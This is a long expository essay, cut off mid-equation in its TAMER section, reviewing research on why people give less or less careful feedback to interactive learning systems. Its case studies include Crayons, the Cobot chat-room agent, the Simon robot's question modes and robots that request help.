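# Why people stop paying attention when machine-learning systems ask for repeated feedback

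## What interactive feedback is and the ways it can fall off

Many machine-learning systems depend on repeated feedback from a person, who may label examples, reward or punish an agent's behaviour, pick the better of two results, or approve a command before a coding agent runs it. As the requests accumulate, people tend to give less feedback or give it less carefully. Sometimes they are tired, which is the usual explanation. They also do this because the system has already learned what they wanted to teach it, because nothing they do seems to change it, or because the earlier requests were harmless and the next one probably is too.

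The remedy for a drop in feedback depends on its cause. A rest break may help a tired person, but it won't help someone who has stopped because the job is done.

### Train, inspect, correct

In conventional machine learning, the people who know the subject are usually not the people who build the model, and feedback passes between them slowly. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a project on protein structures in which machine-learning specialists grouped the proteins by computer, met with biochemists who told them whether two proteins belonged together, and adjusted the parameters before the next meeting. Interactive machine learning shortens this process to a single sitting. The paper defines its updates as rapid (the model changes immediately after the user's input), focused (only one aspect of the model changes) and incremental (each change is small).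 The user sees what the last input did and uses that to choose the next one.

Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen brought the term into research on human-computer interaction in 2003. Their example was Crayons, a tool for interface designers who knew nothing about image processing but wanted a camera to pick out a hand or a laser spot. In *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, Fails and Olsen (2003) call the procedure a loop of painting, viewing and correcting. The designer loads some photographs, creates one "crayon" for skin and another for background, and scribbles a little of each over the first picture. The program then trains a classifier, which labels every pixel as skin or background, and shows the result as a translucent tint over the photograph. The first classifier labeled too much of the picture as background, so the designer painted more skin where it had gone wrong. The next version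 caught most of the hand but also labeled some of the background as skin, which the designer corrected with more painting.

Fails and Olsen designed their system for speed, aiming to retrain it in one to three seconds. They used a deliberately rough decision tree, a classifier that sorts items through a series of threshold tests, and had it search for thresholds only in the middle fifth of each feature's values. They accepted a weaker classifier because the designer could correct its mistakes quickly, but this works only while the designer keeps checking the results.

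Five briefly trained users tried the tool on four problems, working on each until 98% of the pixels matched the researchers' hand-made classification. Average times ranged from 39 seconds for the laser spot to 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin. Users who checked the results often and painted little between rounds finished sooner than users who painted a lot, and four of the five said they mainly watched what the classifier got right and wrong. The researchers acknowledge that five people are too few for statistics, and because no task took anyone longer than seven minutes, the test could hardly have shown users losing attention.

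Designers using Crayons typically painted around 100,000 of the more than one million pixels in twenty images, because they painted only those that needed correcting. As the classifier improves, fewer pixels need correcting, so a falling rate of feedback in this tool is a sign of success.

### Labels, rewards and the oracle

A stroke of the crayon is a label, a person's statement of the right answer for an example. Labels suit tasks in which each item has an answer. Researchers often use reinforcement learning for robots and game characters, which act over time. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, the reward, after it acts, and it searches for a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) that gets more reward. A programmer usually writes the formula for the reward, but in the interactive version a person supplies human reward, for instance by clicking a plus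 or minus button after watching what the agent just did.

In active learning, the learner rather than the user decides when feedback is given. It selects examples, and might choose those it is least certain about, then puts each one to a person as a query. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) gives the rationale that a learner can reach greater accuracy with fewer labels if it chooses its own training data. The field calls whoever answers the queries the oracle. The people who fill this role make mistakes, but theoretical work treats the oracle as simply a way to obtain the true label, as Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) observe in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*.

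The assumption has lasted beyond active learning. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the system infers a reward function from the choices. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for such methods, noted that earlier researchers had tested their algorithms on a simulated teacher who always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. They therefore built simulated teachers that make mistakes. One chooses by chance, with odds that depend on the difference in reward between the clips. Another answers 10% of queries wrongly. Two leading algorithms did fairly well with correct labels but often did badly with these two teachers, so errors in feedback clearly matter. But the teacher with the 10% error rate is no more likely to make a mistake on the thousandth query than on the first, so it doesn't simulate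 a person who tires or loses interest.

Fewer than half of 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 tested their algorithms on people other than the studies' own authors, according to a count in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

Amershi and colleagues object that users are people, not oracles. Active learning had done well in text classification and object recognition, where project owners often pay annotators to label for long periods. A person teaching a robot at home has no such arrangement, and in one experiment they cite, a robot's constant questions annoyed its teachers and led some to lose track of what they were teaching. People also give more positive than negative reward, and they reward objects they want the agent to pick up next, even when the experimenter has told them that they cannot direct its actions. The algorithm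 then treats their advice about what to do next as feedback on what the agent has already done.

The objection rests on the idea that people put time into improving a learner if they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. The best evidence that Amershi and colleagues offer comes from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Users told about the value of their ratings to the community gave more ratings than users told nothing, and users told about the value to people with similar tastes gave more still. *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* (Dudley and Kristensson, 2018) similarly describes users as weighing gain against effort and settling for good enough. It adds that training has no natural end, since a model that is right every time may be impossible or not even desirable. Someone has to decide when to stop, and a user who stops early may have decided sensibly.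 Amershi and colleagues chose their cases to make a point about users, so the cases show that the oracle assumption can fail, but not how often it does.

### Three things that can decline

Feedback can fall off in three ways, any of which can happen without the others. People may give less of it, providing fewer labels or rewards and leaving more queries unanswered. They may keep answering but get more answers wrong. Or their mental model, the working picture of what the system knows and how it will behave, may decay. In Crayons, the amount of feedback drops as the classifier improves, but nothing suggests that the later strokes are less accurate than the early ones.

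Paid annotation can show the reverse pattern, in which people keep giving feedback but seem to pay less attention. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled successive batches of text. Their average run of identical consecutive labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, with two of the three accounting for most of the change. Runs of five or more also became more common in the same late batches in which agreement between annotators fell most steeply. Long runs are only indirect evidence of inattention, since a batch with more texts of one kind would also lengthen them, but the fall in agreement makes inattention the more likely explanation.

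People's mental model of a system can become more or less favorable even when the system's accuracy stays the same. The clearest demonstration comes from Honeycutt and colleagues, who ran experiments with a simulated system whose accuracy never changed. In the first, participants reviewed objects that the system had detected in photographs. Some corrected the boxes drawn around the objects, and others said only whether the classification was accurate. Both groups came to believe that the system was getting worse. When the researchers moved the design to text classification, where participants made corrections by adjusting a list of the words most relevant to a topic, participants believed that the system was getting better.

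How feedback declines depends partly on the interface. A trainer with a plus and a minus button can stop pressing them, and the amount of feedback falls. A permission prompt, an AI agent's request for approval before it acts, holds up the work until somebody answers it, so users who have stopped reading the prompts still answer every one. Their inattention lowers the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that they stop, but not the number of responses.

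### Fatigue and its rivals

In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) state the common view of user fatigue, that "humans tend to reduce the quantity of feedback they give over time". They write that the quality also falls because people give less positive feedback over time. For the fall in quantity, they cite Cobot, a chat-room agent from the early 2000s, and two later studies of how people teach with rewards.

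The claim about quality is weaker than it looks, because a trainer who stops praising what an agent now does routinely may be judging it accurately against a higher standard. Fatigue also doesn't easily explain other findings in the survey. People give more positive feedback when they notice that the agent is improving, though in a different set of experiments they gave less of it as the agent took up the strategies they had been teaching. They stop criticising an agent once it has learned the task. They also give more feedback when an agent, such as a simulated cook, displays uncertainty, which they would not do if they were too tired to respond.

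At least seven explanations are available, and each predicts something that the others do not, or not as strongly.

- Fatigue, in the strict sense, is a fall in feedback caused by the effort already spent on giving it. The decline should follow the number of answers a person has given, whatever the learner is doing, and rest should reverse it. Modellers sometimes build this in from the start. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which concerns systems that divide cases between a model and a human expert, the simulated expert errs with probability $1 - w(\rho_t)$. Here $\rho_t$ is the expert's cumulative workload at step $t$, and the performance curve $w$ has a warm-up phase followed by an S-shaped decline.
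- Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus because it has been repeated. If it is at work, a prompt that looks different should restore attention without any rest.
- A satisfied trainer stops because the learner now does what the trainer wanted. Feedback should then fall as performance rises, and return when the learner starts to fail or the task changes.
- Policy-dependent feedback judges an action against how well the agent has been behaving, and not on a fixed scale. The sign of it is that the same action earns praise from a novice agent and nothing, or even a reprimand, from the same trainer later on.
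- Users may see no effect of their input. Dudley and Kristensson point out that a model can need many corrections before it visibly changes, and that this frustrates people. On this account, feedback should hold up among users who can see a change and sag among users who cannot, after equal numbers of requests.
- Loss of control is a complaint about who runs the exchange. It gains support if people who choose when to take questions stay engaged through as many of them as people who have no choice.
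- Errors may be too rare to keep a reviewer looking. Psychologists know a related effect from watchkeeping, the vigilance decrement, in which detection of rare signals falls as the watch goes on. The catch rate should improve when errors become more common, with the length of the session unchanged.

These causes can act together, and an ordinary training session does little to separate them. As the session goes on, the person has answered more questions and seen more identical prompts, while the learner has usually improved and makes fewer errors. A decline in feedback over time is therefore compatible with nearly all of these causes. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to hold something constant. One way is to fix the learner's accuracy, as Honeycutt and colleagues did. Another is to give a half-trained agent to a new trainer and see whether that person gives more feedback than the original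 trainer.

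## Cobot: a chat-room agent whose users stopped rewarding it

An early and unusually long record of people training an agent comes from LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Everyone in a room shares one chat channel, where users talk and type verbs such as "hug" or "comfort", which appear to the others as actions. In September 1999, researchers at AT&T Labs connected a program called Cobot to the Living Room, a busy public room that usually held five to twenty people.

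At first Cobot responded only when somebody addressed it. It kept statistics on who interacted with whom, answered questions about those statistics, and could hold a crude conversation. On 10 May 2000 the researchers began letting it speak unprompted and gave users a way to train it. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes the next five months. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Cobot was the first software agent to learn from both people's rewards and their punishments.

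### How users trained it

Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. One was to stay silent. Four introduced a topic, either by announcing that Cobot wanted to discuss sports or politics, or by quoting a sentence from the sports or politics section of the Boston Globe. Two started a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces a sentiment and everyone who shares it joins in. Cobot built one kind from a noun in the recent conversation and the other from a verb phrase. It could also remark on the mood of the room, or introduce two users it had never seen interact.

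Users could answer with two new commands, "reward" and "punish", which sent Cobot a positive or negative number. The researchers also counted some verbs that people already used on one another, with "hug" as approval and "spank" as disapproval, but gave these less weight. Cobot credited any feedback to whichever of its nine actions it had taken most recently. This caused some errors, because Cobot also replied to people who addressed it, and a user who rewarded one of those replies might unknowingly be rewarding an unrelated roll call.

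Cobot learned a separate policy for each user. The researchers expected a few people to do much of the training and did not want them to control what everyone else saw. They also wanted Cobot to learn quickly, because they thought users would soon lose interest if their training had no visible effect. Separate policies helped by keeping each learning problem small.

To choose an action, Cobot mixed the policies of the users in the room. For the method, the researchers refer to Shelton, in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, which gives each person present a limited number of votes. If $x$ is the situation and $a$ an action, the probability of taking that action is

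$$\pi(x,a) = \frac{\sum_s \alpha_s(x)\,v_s(x,a)}{\sum_s \alpha_s(x)}$$

Here $v_s(x,a)$ is person $s$'s vote for the action, and $\alpha_s(x)$ is the share of that person's total influence that goes to this situation. A person's votes in any situation add up to 1, and their shares across all situations also add up to 1. Someone who gives rewards twice as large as everybody else's therefore gets no extra control.

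### Who gave the feedback

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, about one every three and a half minutes. A total of 254 users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, or about 5%.

Users of current tools can give feedback much less often than Cobot's five in a hundred. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers whose coding assistant had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response. The developers rated about 0.6% of turns, which the researchers attributed to a lack of motivation to interrupt their work. The comparison is loose because Cobot's figure includes hugs and a whole room of people could respond to Cobot.

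Most of Cobot's users gave very little feedback. Of the 254, 218 gave 20 or fewer feedback events over the five months, and only 15 gave 50 or more. The most active trainer the researchers describe, "User M", gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total. The 15 heaviest trainers must have given at least 1,294 between them, so any average over all users depends heavily on a few people. For the vast majority, Cobot learned to choose among its nine actions almost evenly, because they had given it too little feedback to reveal any strong preference they might have had.

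### Less feedback, better behaviour

Cobot's average reward fell, whereas the usual sign of success in reinforcement learning is a rise. Since this could have meant that users were growing annoyed, the researchers also plotted the absolute reward, which counts a punishment as much as a reward of the same size. The absolute reward fell too, although it would have stayed level if users had simply switched from praise to criticism.

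Cobot was nevertheless learning what its most active trainers wanted. The researchers measured each policy's entropy, $H = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$, which is about 2.2 when all nine actions are equally likely and 0 when the agent always does the same thing. User M liked roll calls, and the policy for M chose them with probability 0.99 and had an entropy of 0.03. An even split between the two kinds of roll call would give an entropy of about 0.7, so nearly all the probability must have gone to one of them.

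User S gave only 69 feedback events, and the result was weaker. The policy for S gave a probability of 0.38 to remarks about the mood of the room, compared with 0.11 if every action had been equally likely, and its entropy was 1.93.

Under these policies, Cobot's choices shifted toward M's or S's preferences when that user was in the room and became more even again when the user left. The researchers ranked the nine actions by the rewards each user gave, by the learned policy and by how much more often Cobot took them when that user was present. The three rankings agreed almost perfectly for M and very strongly for S. Yet both users gave feedback less often as the trial went on.

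How steeply it fell is harder to say, because the curves are running averages. The height of the absolute curve after $T$ actions is

$$\bar{A}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|r_t|$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for action $t$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users gave 0.10 units of feedback per action for the first 10,000 actions and a steady 0.04 from then on. The running average would be 0.07 after 20,000 actions and 0.05 after 60,000. It would still be falling, although the actual rate had not changed for 50,000 actions. A brief burst of curiosity followed by steady training could therefore produce much the same curve as a five-month decline.

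The absolute curve also adds up the strength of feedback, not how often people gave it. A user who switched from the "reward" command to a friendly hug would have lowered the curve while giving feedback just as often.

### Satisfied, bored or absent

Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that tastes change. LambdaMOO users valued novelty highly and could come to find a once-exciting feature irritating. The other is that once Cobot seemed to be behaving as they wished, users saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake.

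The researchers base the first explanation mostly on their own experience as users, and they concede that it is difficult to quantify. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), a longer journal account, offers some indirect support. Before Cobot could do anything useful, users directed about three of every thousand events in the Living Room at it. After it began answering questions about social statistics, the figure rose to more than fifty. Interaction also jumped suddenly when later features arrived, and although it sometimes levelled off, it stayed higher than before each one. These figures show that new features drew attention, but they cover every kind of interaction, so they are weak evidence about training in particular.

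Boredom appears more directly in "User O", who seemed to dislike roll calls when there had already been several or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. But O's boredom was visible only because it changed the feedback O gave. Boredom would reduce the total amount of feedback only if bored users stopped giving it.

The researchers cite Users M and S as strong evidence for the second explanation. M fits it well. As Cobot learned to make more roll calls in M's presence, M had more chances to reward them, so M's feedback should have risen if M had gone on rewarding roll calls at the same rate. But M may have trained Cobot mainly by punishing the other actions, in which case feedback would have dropped automatically as those actions became rarer. Either way, the decline would come from Cobot's success. S is less convincing. If S stopped out of satisfaction, S was satisfied with a policy that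 still gave 62% of its probability to actions other than the favourite.

Even M's case doesn't rule out a change of taste. The close match between M's preferences and Cobot's policy is based on M's average rewards over the whole trial. If M had liked roll calls in June, tired of them by September and stopped commenting, the match could have looked just as good. M may also have visited less often. It is unclear from the description of the graph whether M's curve counts only the actions Cobot took while M was there. If it counts all of them, M's absences alone could have lowered it.

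Tiredness is a poor explanation for these two users. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) lists boredom and fatigue among the reasons human teachers give less feedback as learning progresses, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite Cobot when discussing user fatigue. But on average, M gave feedback about four times a day, and S about once every two days. They may have given their feedback in a few long sessions, but the totals don't suggest exhausting work.

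Satisfaction doesn't easily explain the decline across the whole group, because Cobot had learned almost nothing about what most users wanted. Some of them may have been happy with whatever it did, but it seems more likely that many tried the new commands a few times and lost interest, perhaps because they couldn't see any effect, which is what the researchers had feared when they designed the system.

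The trial had only two individuals and no control group, so it can't settle the matter. The researchers could have learned more by secretly resetting M's policy to an even spread and seeing whether M's feedback returned, as it should have if M had stopped because the job was done. Later data would also have helped. In 2001 the researchers wrote that Cobot was still collecting rewards and that they planned to add actions to keep it fresh, but the 2006 article only repeats the reward figures from the same five months.

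### Why average reward misleads

Whatever the cause, the trial exposed a problem with the standard measure of success. Average reward depends on how often people comment as well as on how well the agent behaves. For a single trainer it is roughly

$$\bar{r} = \sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a)\,u(a)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is how often the agent takes an action, $c(a)$ is the chance that the trainer comments on it and $u(a)$ is the value of the comment. An automated reward source responds every time, so $c$ is always 1 and average reward rises as the agent improves. With a person, $c$ can fall faster than $\pi$ improves.

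Suppose a trainer wants only roll calls and never punishes anything. Early on, the agent makes roll calls on 20% of its turns and the trainer rewards half of them, so the average reward is 0.10 per turn. Later, the agent makes them on 90% of its turns, but the trainer rewards only one in twenty, so the average is 0.045. The average reward has fallen by more than half even though the agent does what the trainer wants more than four times as often.

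A drop in feedback doesn't prove success either. LambdaMOO users could "gag" an object to hide all its text. A user who gagged Cobot out of irritation would also have stopped punishing it, and would have looked much like a contented user in the reward log.

Silence may be a better sign in some settings than in others. When Nam and colleagues used a language model to rate the tone of developers' messages to their coding assistant, about 7% of turns were negative and only 1% positive. Developers who kept using the tool mostly had average scores close to neutral, while those who left had more varied and more negative scores. The correlation was weak (0.15), but it suggests that developers who said little about the assistant were often content enough to keep using it.

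Isbell and colleagues preferred to judge Cobot by whether its choices matched the preferences its users had expressed. This measure doesn't require steady feedback, but it assumes that users who have stopped responding still want the same things.

The learning algorithm has the same difficulty. If it counts silence as a reward of zero, it may lower its estimate of an action's value when the trainer has merely stopped praising it. Some later algorithms try to infer what a particular trainer's silence means. Another option is to ignore silence. Kongsilp (2026) tested this in *Learning through Discernment* with simulated shoppers and a small language model that retrained every night on its own successful work. A separate classifier read the shoppers' reactions and discarded any that were silent or vague. Over two weeks, four of five runs stayed close to the results of a model that learned from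 the true outcomes. But the classifier accepted few examples to learn from, and by day 60 performance had fallen to that of a model that judged its own work.

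## Simon: a robot that asked its teacher a question every turn

Cobot's users commented when they felt like it, and most gave very little feedback. Simon, a humanoid robot at the Georgia Institute of Technology, asked its teachers for the feedback it needed. In a pilot study described in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, by Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, it asked with gestures alone. It pointed at the object to be replaced, looked toward a group of other objects, and lit up its ears in the colour of the replacement it was requesting.

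Cakmak (2012) reports in the doctoral thesis *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* that most participants misunderstood the gestures. One who understood them wanted to "disobey" the robot and sometimes "gave in" out of "pity". But people who taught a version of Simon that asked no questions wished it would ask, or that they could find out what it didn't understand. For the main experiment, the researchers gave Simon a voice and varied how often it asked questions.

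### How Simon chose a question

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach Simon four concepts using paper shapes. The 24 shapes were squares, triangles and circles in four colours and two sizes. Placing one shape above another gave 552 possible pairs, and each concept was a rule about pairs. A HOUSE, for example, was a pink triangle of any size above a square of any size or colour. On each turn the teacher arranged a pair and either told Simon whether it was a house or tested Simon by asking.

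Simon kept track of every rule that fitted the examples so far. Suppose the teacher starts with a large pink triangle above a large yellow square and says that it is a house. Each of the six features (the colour, shape and size of both pieces) might or might not matter, so $2^6 = 64$ rules fit, including the one that accepts any pair. The teacher then swaps the pink triangle for an orange one and says that this is not a house. Only the top colour has changed, so the top must be pink, and 32 rules remain. Next the teacher shows the original pair with both pieces small and says that it is a house, so size doesn't matter and 8 rules remain. They all require a pink top, but differ in whether they also require a triangular top, a square bottom or a yellow bottom.

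Simon now looks for a pair that splits these rules as evenly as possible. A large pink triangle above a small yellow square satisfies all eight, so asking about it would teach Simon nothing. A small pink triangle above a small green square is more useful because it satisfies four rules and fails the four that require a yellow bottom, so either answer eliminates half the rules. This method is called query by committee, and the surviving rules are the committee. To allow for a teacher's mistakes, Simon scored each rule by the number of examples it fitted and kept the rules with the highest score, so one wrong label did not permanently eliminate the right rule.

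If every question halves the list, a learner with $n$ features needs $n + 1$ labelled examples, provided the first is positive, so Simon needs seven. A perfect teacher could use just five examples, starting with two houses that differ in every irrelevant feature and then showing one near miss for each of the three features that matter. Cakmak found that people rarely teach this well without instruction.

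Simon could ask the teacher to replace only one piece at a time, a handicap that affected the results. If the best pair required changing both pieces, Simon had to ask twice, and it might already have the answer for the pair in between.

### Four modes

In the silent mode, Simon never asked questions. In the every-turn mode, it asked for a particular pair after each label from the teacher. In the conditional mode, it asked when the teacher's examples had stopped being informative or when few of the possible pairs were still informative. The two accounts of the experiment give different cutoffs. In the 2010 paper, Simon asked when more than 80% of pairs were uninformative, while the thesis describes a stricter threshold of about 98%. In the invitation mode, Simon asked only after the teacher said, "do you have any questions?"

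The experimenter told participants that they didn't have to do what Simon requested. They taught each concept until they thought that Simon had learned it or had stopped making progress. These are the averages that Cakmak reports:

| | Silent | Every turn | Conditional | By invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers who taught the concept exactly | 6 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Labelled examples needed to do so | 10.67 | 8.29 | 8.35 | 9.30 |
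| Simon's final F1 score | 77.8% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Teacher's estimate of Simon's accuracy | 88.1% | 95.3% | 94.3% | 91.4% |
| Length of session (minutes) | 6.82 | 5.48 | 5.70 | 6.30 |
| Questions Simon asked | none | 6.46 | 3.04 | 3.29 |
| Questions the teacher answered | none | 78.8% | 68.6% | 65.6% |
| Who had control (7 = Simon) | 2.50 | 4.46 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Difficulty (7 = hardest) | 2.92 | 2.17 | 3.00 | 2.88 |
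| Clarity of mental model (7 = clearest) | 4.08 | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| Enjoyment (7 = most) | 4.92 | 5.46 | 5.46 | 6.04 |

The F1 score combines the share of Simon's "houses" that really were houses with the share of real houses that it recognised.

### Better learning, with a flaw in the comparison

Simon learned significantly better in all three questioning modes than in the silent one, and the three did not differ significantly from each other. Without questions, three quarters of the teachers left Simon with more than one possible rule, or with the wrong one. Cakmak and colleagues think people struggle to remember which cases they have covered, even when there are only a few hundred.

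However, everyone taught Simon in the silent mode first, so they had already practised before it asked any questions. Practice is unlikely to explain most of the jump from 6 exact results to between 20 and 24, because Simon's questions were designed to eliminate wrong rules regardless of the teacher's skill. Practice could more easily explain the higher ratings, since people may well find a second session with an unfamiliar robot clearer and more fun than the first, whatever the robot does.

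The researchers varied the order of the three questioning modes, so practice shouldn't favour any of them. But they always paired each mode with the same concept (SNOWMAN for every-turn, ALIEN for conditional, ICE CREAM for invitation), and many participants rated difficulty by how intuitive they found the concept.

The fixed order offers a weak check on tiredness. The sessions with questions came later, so they should have gone worse if teachers were getting tired. Teachers rated them as more enjoyable on average, but the four sessions totaled only about 24 minutes of teaching.

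Teachers also overestimated Simon's accuracy by about 10 percentage points in the silent mode and underestimated it by 4 to 6 points in the others. Cakmak and colleagues conclude that questions gave teachers a more accurate picture, and they warn that overestimates lead people to stop too early. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers asked teachers what percentage of future objects Simon would identify correctly and then compared the answers with its F1 score. Only 16 of the 552 pairs are houses, so a robot that always answered "no" would be right 97% of the time but have an F1 score of zero. Some of the teachers' apparent overconfidence may come from this mismatch.

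Because they underestimated Simon, teachers also kept teaching after it had nothing left to learn. Sessions in which Simon asked questions were not significantly shorter than those in which it asked none.

### Did the teachers stop thinking?

The study has become known instead for finding that the robot's constant questions annoyed teachers and made them lose focus, which Amershi and colleagues cite against the oracle assumption. They also write that the questions worsened teachers' mental models of how the robot learned.

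The ratings show no such decline. Teachers rated their mental model one point clearer in the every-turn mode than in the silent mode, and only 0.09 points less clear than in the other two questioning modes. The improvement over the silent mode just missed statistical significance, so it doesn't establish that constant questions made the mental model clearer. Teachers also rated the every-turn mode the easiest of the four. A direct comparison found it significantly easier than the silent mode, although the test across all four modes just missed significance.

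The evidence for lost focus comes from written comments. Those Cakmak selected include complaints that the every-turn mode "turned my brain off", "made me feel unnecessary" and was annoying because Simon "constantly asked questions". There is no count of how many people felt this way. One positive comment about the same mode, "I didn't have to think", may describe much the same experience from someone who liked it.

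People plausibly stop keeping track of a learner when it chooses all the examples. This could be dangerous if the learner went wrong, but that danger couldn't appear in the experiment because all 24 teachers in this mode taught Simon the exact concept.

The "constant" questioning was six or seven questions in five and a half minutes, or about one every 50 seconds. Accumulated effort is an unlikely explanation for annoyance after so few questions. A loss of control fits better, because teachers felt significantly less in control in the every-turn mode than in any other. Even so, their average rating of 4.46 was close to the midpoint, which meant equal control. The experiment can't separate the effect of control from the effect of the number of questions, because Simon asked about half as many when it had to wait for an invitation.

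The researchers expected people to answer a larger share of the questions when Simon asked less often, but they answered a smaller share. Cakmak's breakdown for two of the modes suggests why. Teachers answered similar shares of the informative questions, about 84% in the every-turn mode and 87% in the conditional mode. But about 26% of Simon's questions in the conditional mode could teach it nothing new, compared with 7% in the every-turn mode, and teachers declined most of those. In the conditional mode, Simon waited until few informative pairs were left, which made it more likely that it could reach one only through a useless intermediate question.

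Instead of labelling the pair that Simon had requested, several teachers tested Simon on it and found that it could already answer correctly. These teachers, at least, were still paying close attention, and some of the unanswered questions reflect good judgement. Cakmak and colleagues suggest that the response rate may also have been lower because people who had been in charge from the start were reluctant to hand over control later.

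### Conditions or an invitation

The researchers proposed the conditional and invitation modes to correct the imbalance they had seen in the pilot. Given a choice between the two, a third of participants preferred the conditional mode because it took less effort and felt more balanced. The other two thirds preferred the invitation mode, which let them decide when Simon could ask questions.

This vote doesn't show that people preferred invitations to constant questions, because the every-turn mode was not an option. The survey also identified the two modes by their concepts, ALIEN and ICE CREAM, so some people may have been voting partly for the concept. The enjoyment ratings do favour the invitation mode, because it scored significantly higher than the silent mode and the every-turn mode did not.

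Some teachers found inviting questions an extra effort, and those who forgot to do it were effectively back in the silent mode. Four of the 24 never taught Simon the exact concept. In the conditional mode, some teachers found the timing of the questions random and confusing. Cakmak and colleagues suggest the invitation mode for expert teachers, who can use the control well. For novices, they recommend either improving the conditional mode or having the robot ask every turn, despite the complaints.

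### Too many questions about films

Amershi and colleagues say a film recommendation system produced similar findings. The original paper, *Simultaneous Learning and Covering with Adversarial Noise* (Guillory and Bilmes, 2011), is mostly mathematics, with a small user study at the end. Guillory and Bilmes built three websites that asked people about the genre, release year, running time and cast they wanted, then recommended something from about 11,000 titles on Netflix.

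The first site discarded a title as soon as one answer ruled it out. The second allowed for mistakes by keeping a title until two answers contradicted it, so it needed more answers to narrow the list. The third also allowed for mistakes, but it treated related genres as partial matches and began recommending titles earlier.

In 59 survey responses, people rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. For asking the right number of questions, the first site scored 3.44, the second 2.83 and the third 2.90. Several people said the second site asked too many, and one complained that its questions were too similar. The third site scored low because its users objected to poor recommendations that came too early. All three sites scored between 4.00 and 4.14 for asking questions that were easy to answer.

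These results support a narrower claim than Amershi and colleagues make. Some people dislike redundant questions, and a system that guards against people's mistakes may have to ask more such questions. Guillory and Bilmes did not measure attention or mental models, so their results are not evidence that questions make people lose focus.

### Later robots that ask for help

Two studies from 2026 also examine when a robot should ask questions, using designs that avoid Simon's fixed order. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people put away household objects while teaching a robot who owned each one, what it was for and where it belonged. Participants wore smart glasses that shared their view with the robot. In one round they volunteered whatever information they thought useful, in another the robot asked questions while they worked, and in another it saved its questions until they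 had finished. It could ask up to three questions per object, and the researchers matched the information it sought in the two questioning rounds.

On a seven-point scale, people rated the burden of working out what the robot still needed to know at 4.67 when they taught unprompted. The rating fell to 2.87 when the robot asked questions afterwards and 2.72 when it asked them during the task. This fits comments from Simon's teachers, who said questions made it easy to see what the robot did and didn't know.

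Questions asked afterwards made people think back more to what they had been doing (5.33, compared with 3.56 during the task), but questions during the task seemed somewhat more disruptive (3.20 against 2.28). The evidence for the disruption is tentative because the test across all three rounds was not significant. Overall workload hardly differed. Eleven people preferred questions during the task, five preferred them afterwards and two preferred to teach unprompted.

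In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that needed help getting unstuck more than it needed teaching. Twenty people supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking the labels it had given to objects in its photographs. Each person did this for three ten-minute periods in random order: one with no alerts, one with alerts based on fixed rules and one with alerts based on a learned policy. The fixed rules triggered an alert when, for example, the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. The learned policy came from simulated missions and tended to request help when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to be able to help.

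The learned policy averaged 10.7 alerts per session, compared with 17.0 under the fixed rules. The robot explored 678 square metres, up from 596, and participants reported a lower workload (39.5 against 43.8 on a standard questionnaire). The share of alerts that led to a useful intervention rose from 47% to 63%. Part of that rise may come from the measure itself, since Jiang and colleagues counted any progress made before the next alert, and fewer alerts leave more time for progress. The design also doesn't separate the benefit of asking less from the benefit of asking at better moments.

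Workload was highest, at 51.5, when the robot never asked for help. Participants then had to keep watching it while they did their other work, and several said alerts spared them this. Even the fixed rules, which interrupted people about once every 35 seconds, felt like less work than no alerts at all. The sessions lasted only ten minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people would still welcome that many alerts after several hours.

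## TAMER: trainers who give less reward as training goes on

TAMER is a framework for building agents that learn from human reward. Unlike Simon, a TAMER agent does not request feedback. It learns only when a person watching it chooses to press a key, so its progress depends on how long people keep pressing. In several experiments, people pressed often at first and much less later, and researchers have tried various ways to get them to give more feedback again.

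Knox and Stone introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). They wanted people who couldn't program to be able to teach an agent by approving or disapproving of what it did.

### How a TAMER agent learns

Suppose the agent is playing Tetris and has to decide where to put the next piece. It describes each possible placement $a$ on the current board $s$ as a list of numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, such as how the placement would change the height of each column and the number of holes. It then predicts how much reward the trainer would give for that placement by taking a weighted sum:

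$$\hat{H}(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

The agent chooses the placement with the highest prediction. If the trainer responds with a reward $h$, positive or negative, the agent corrects its weights in proportion to its error:

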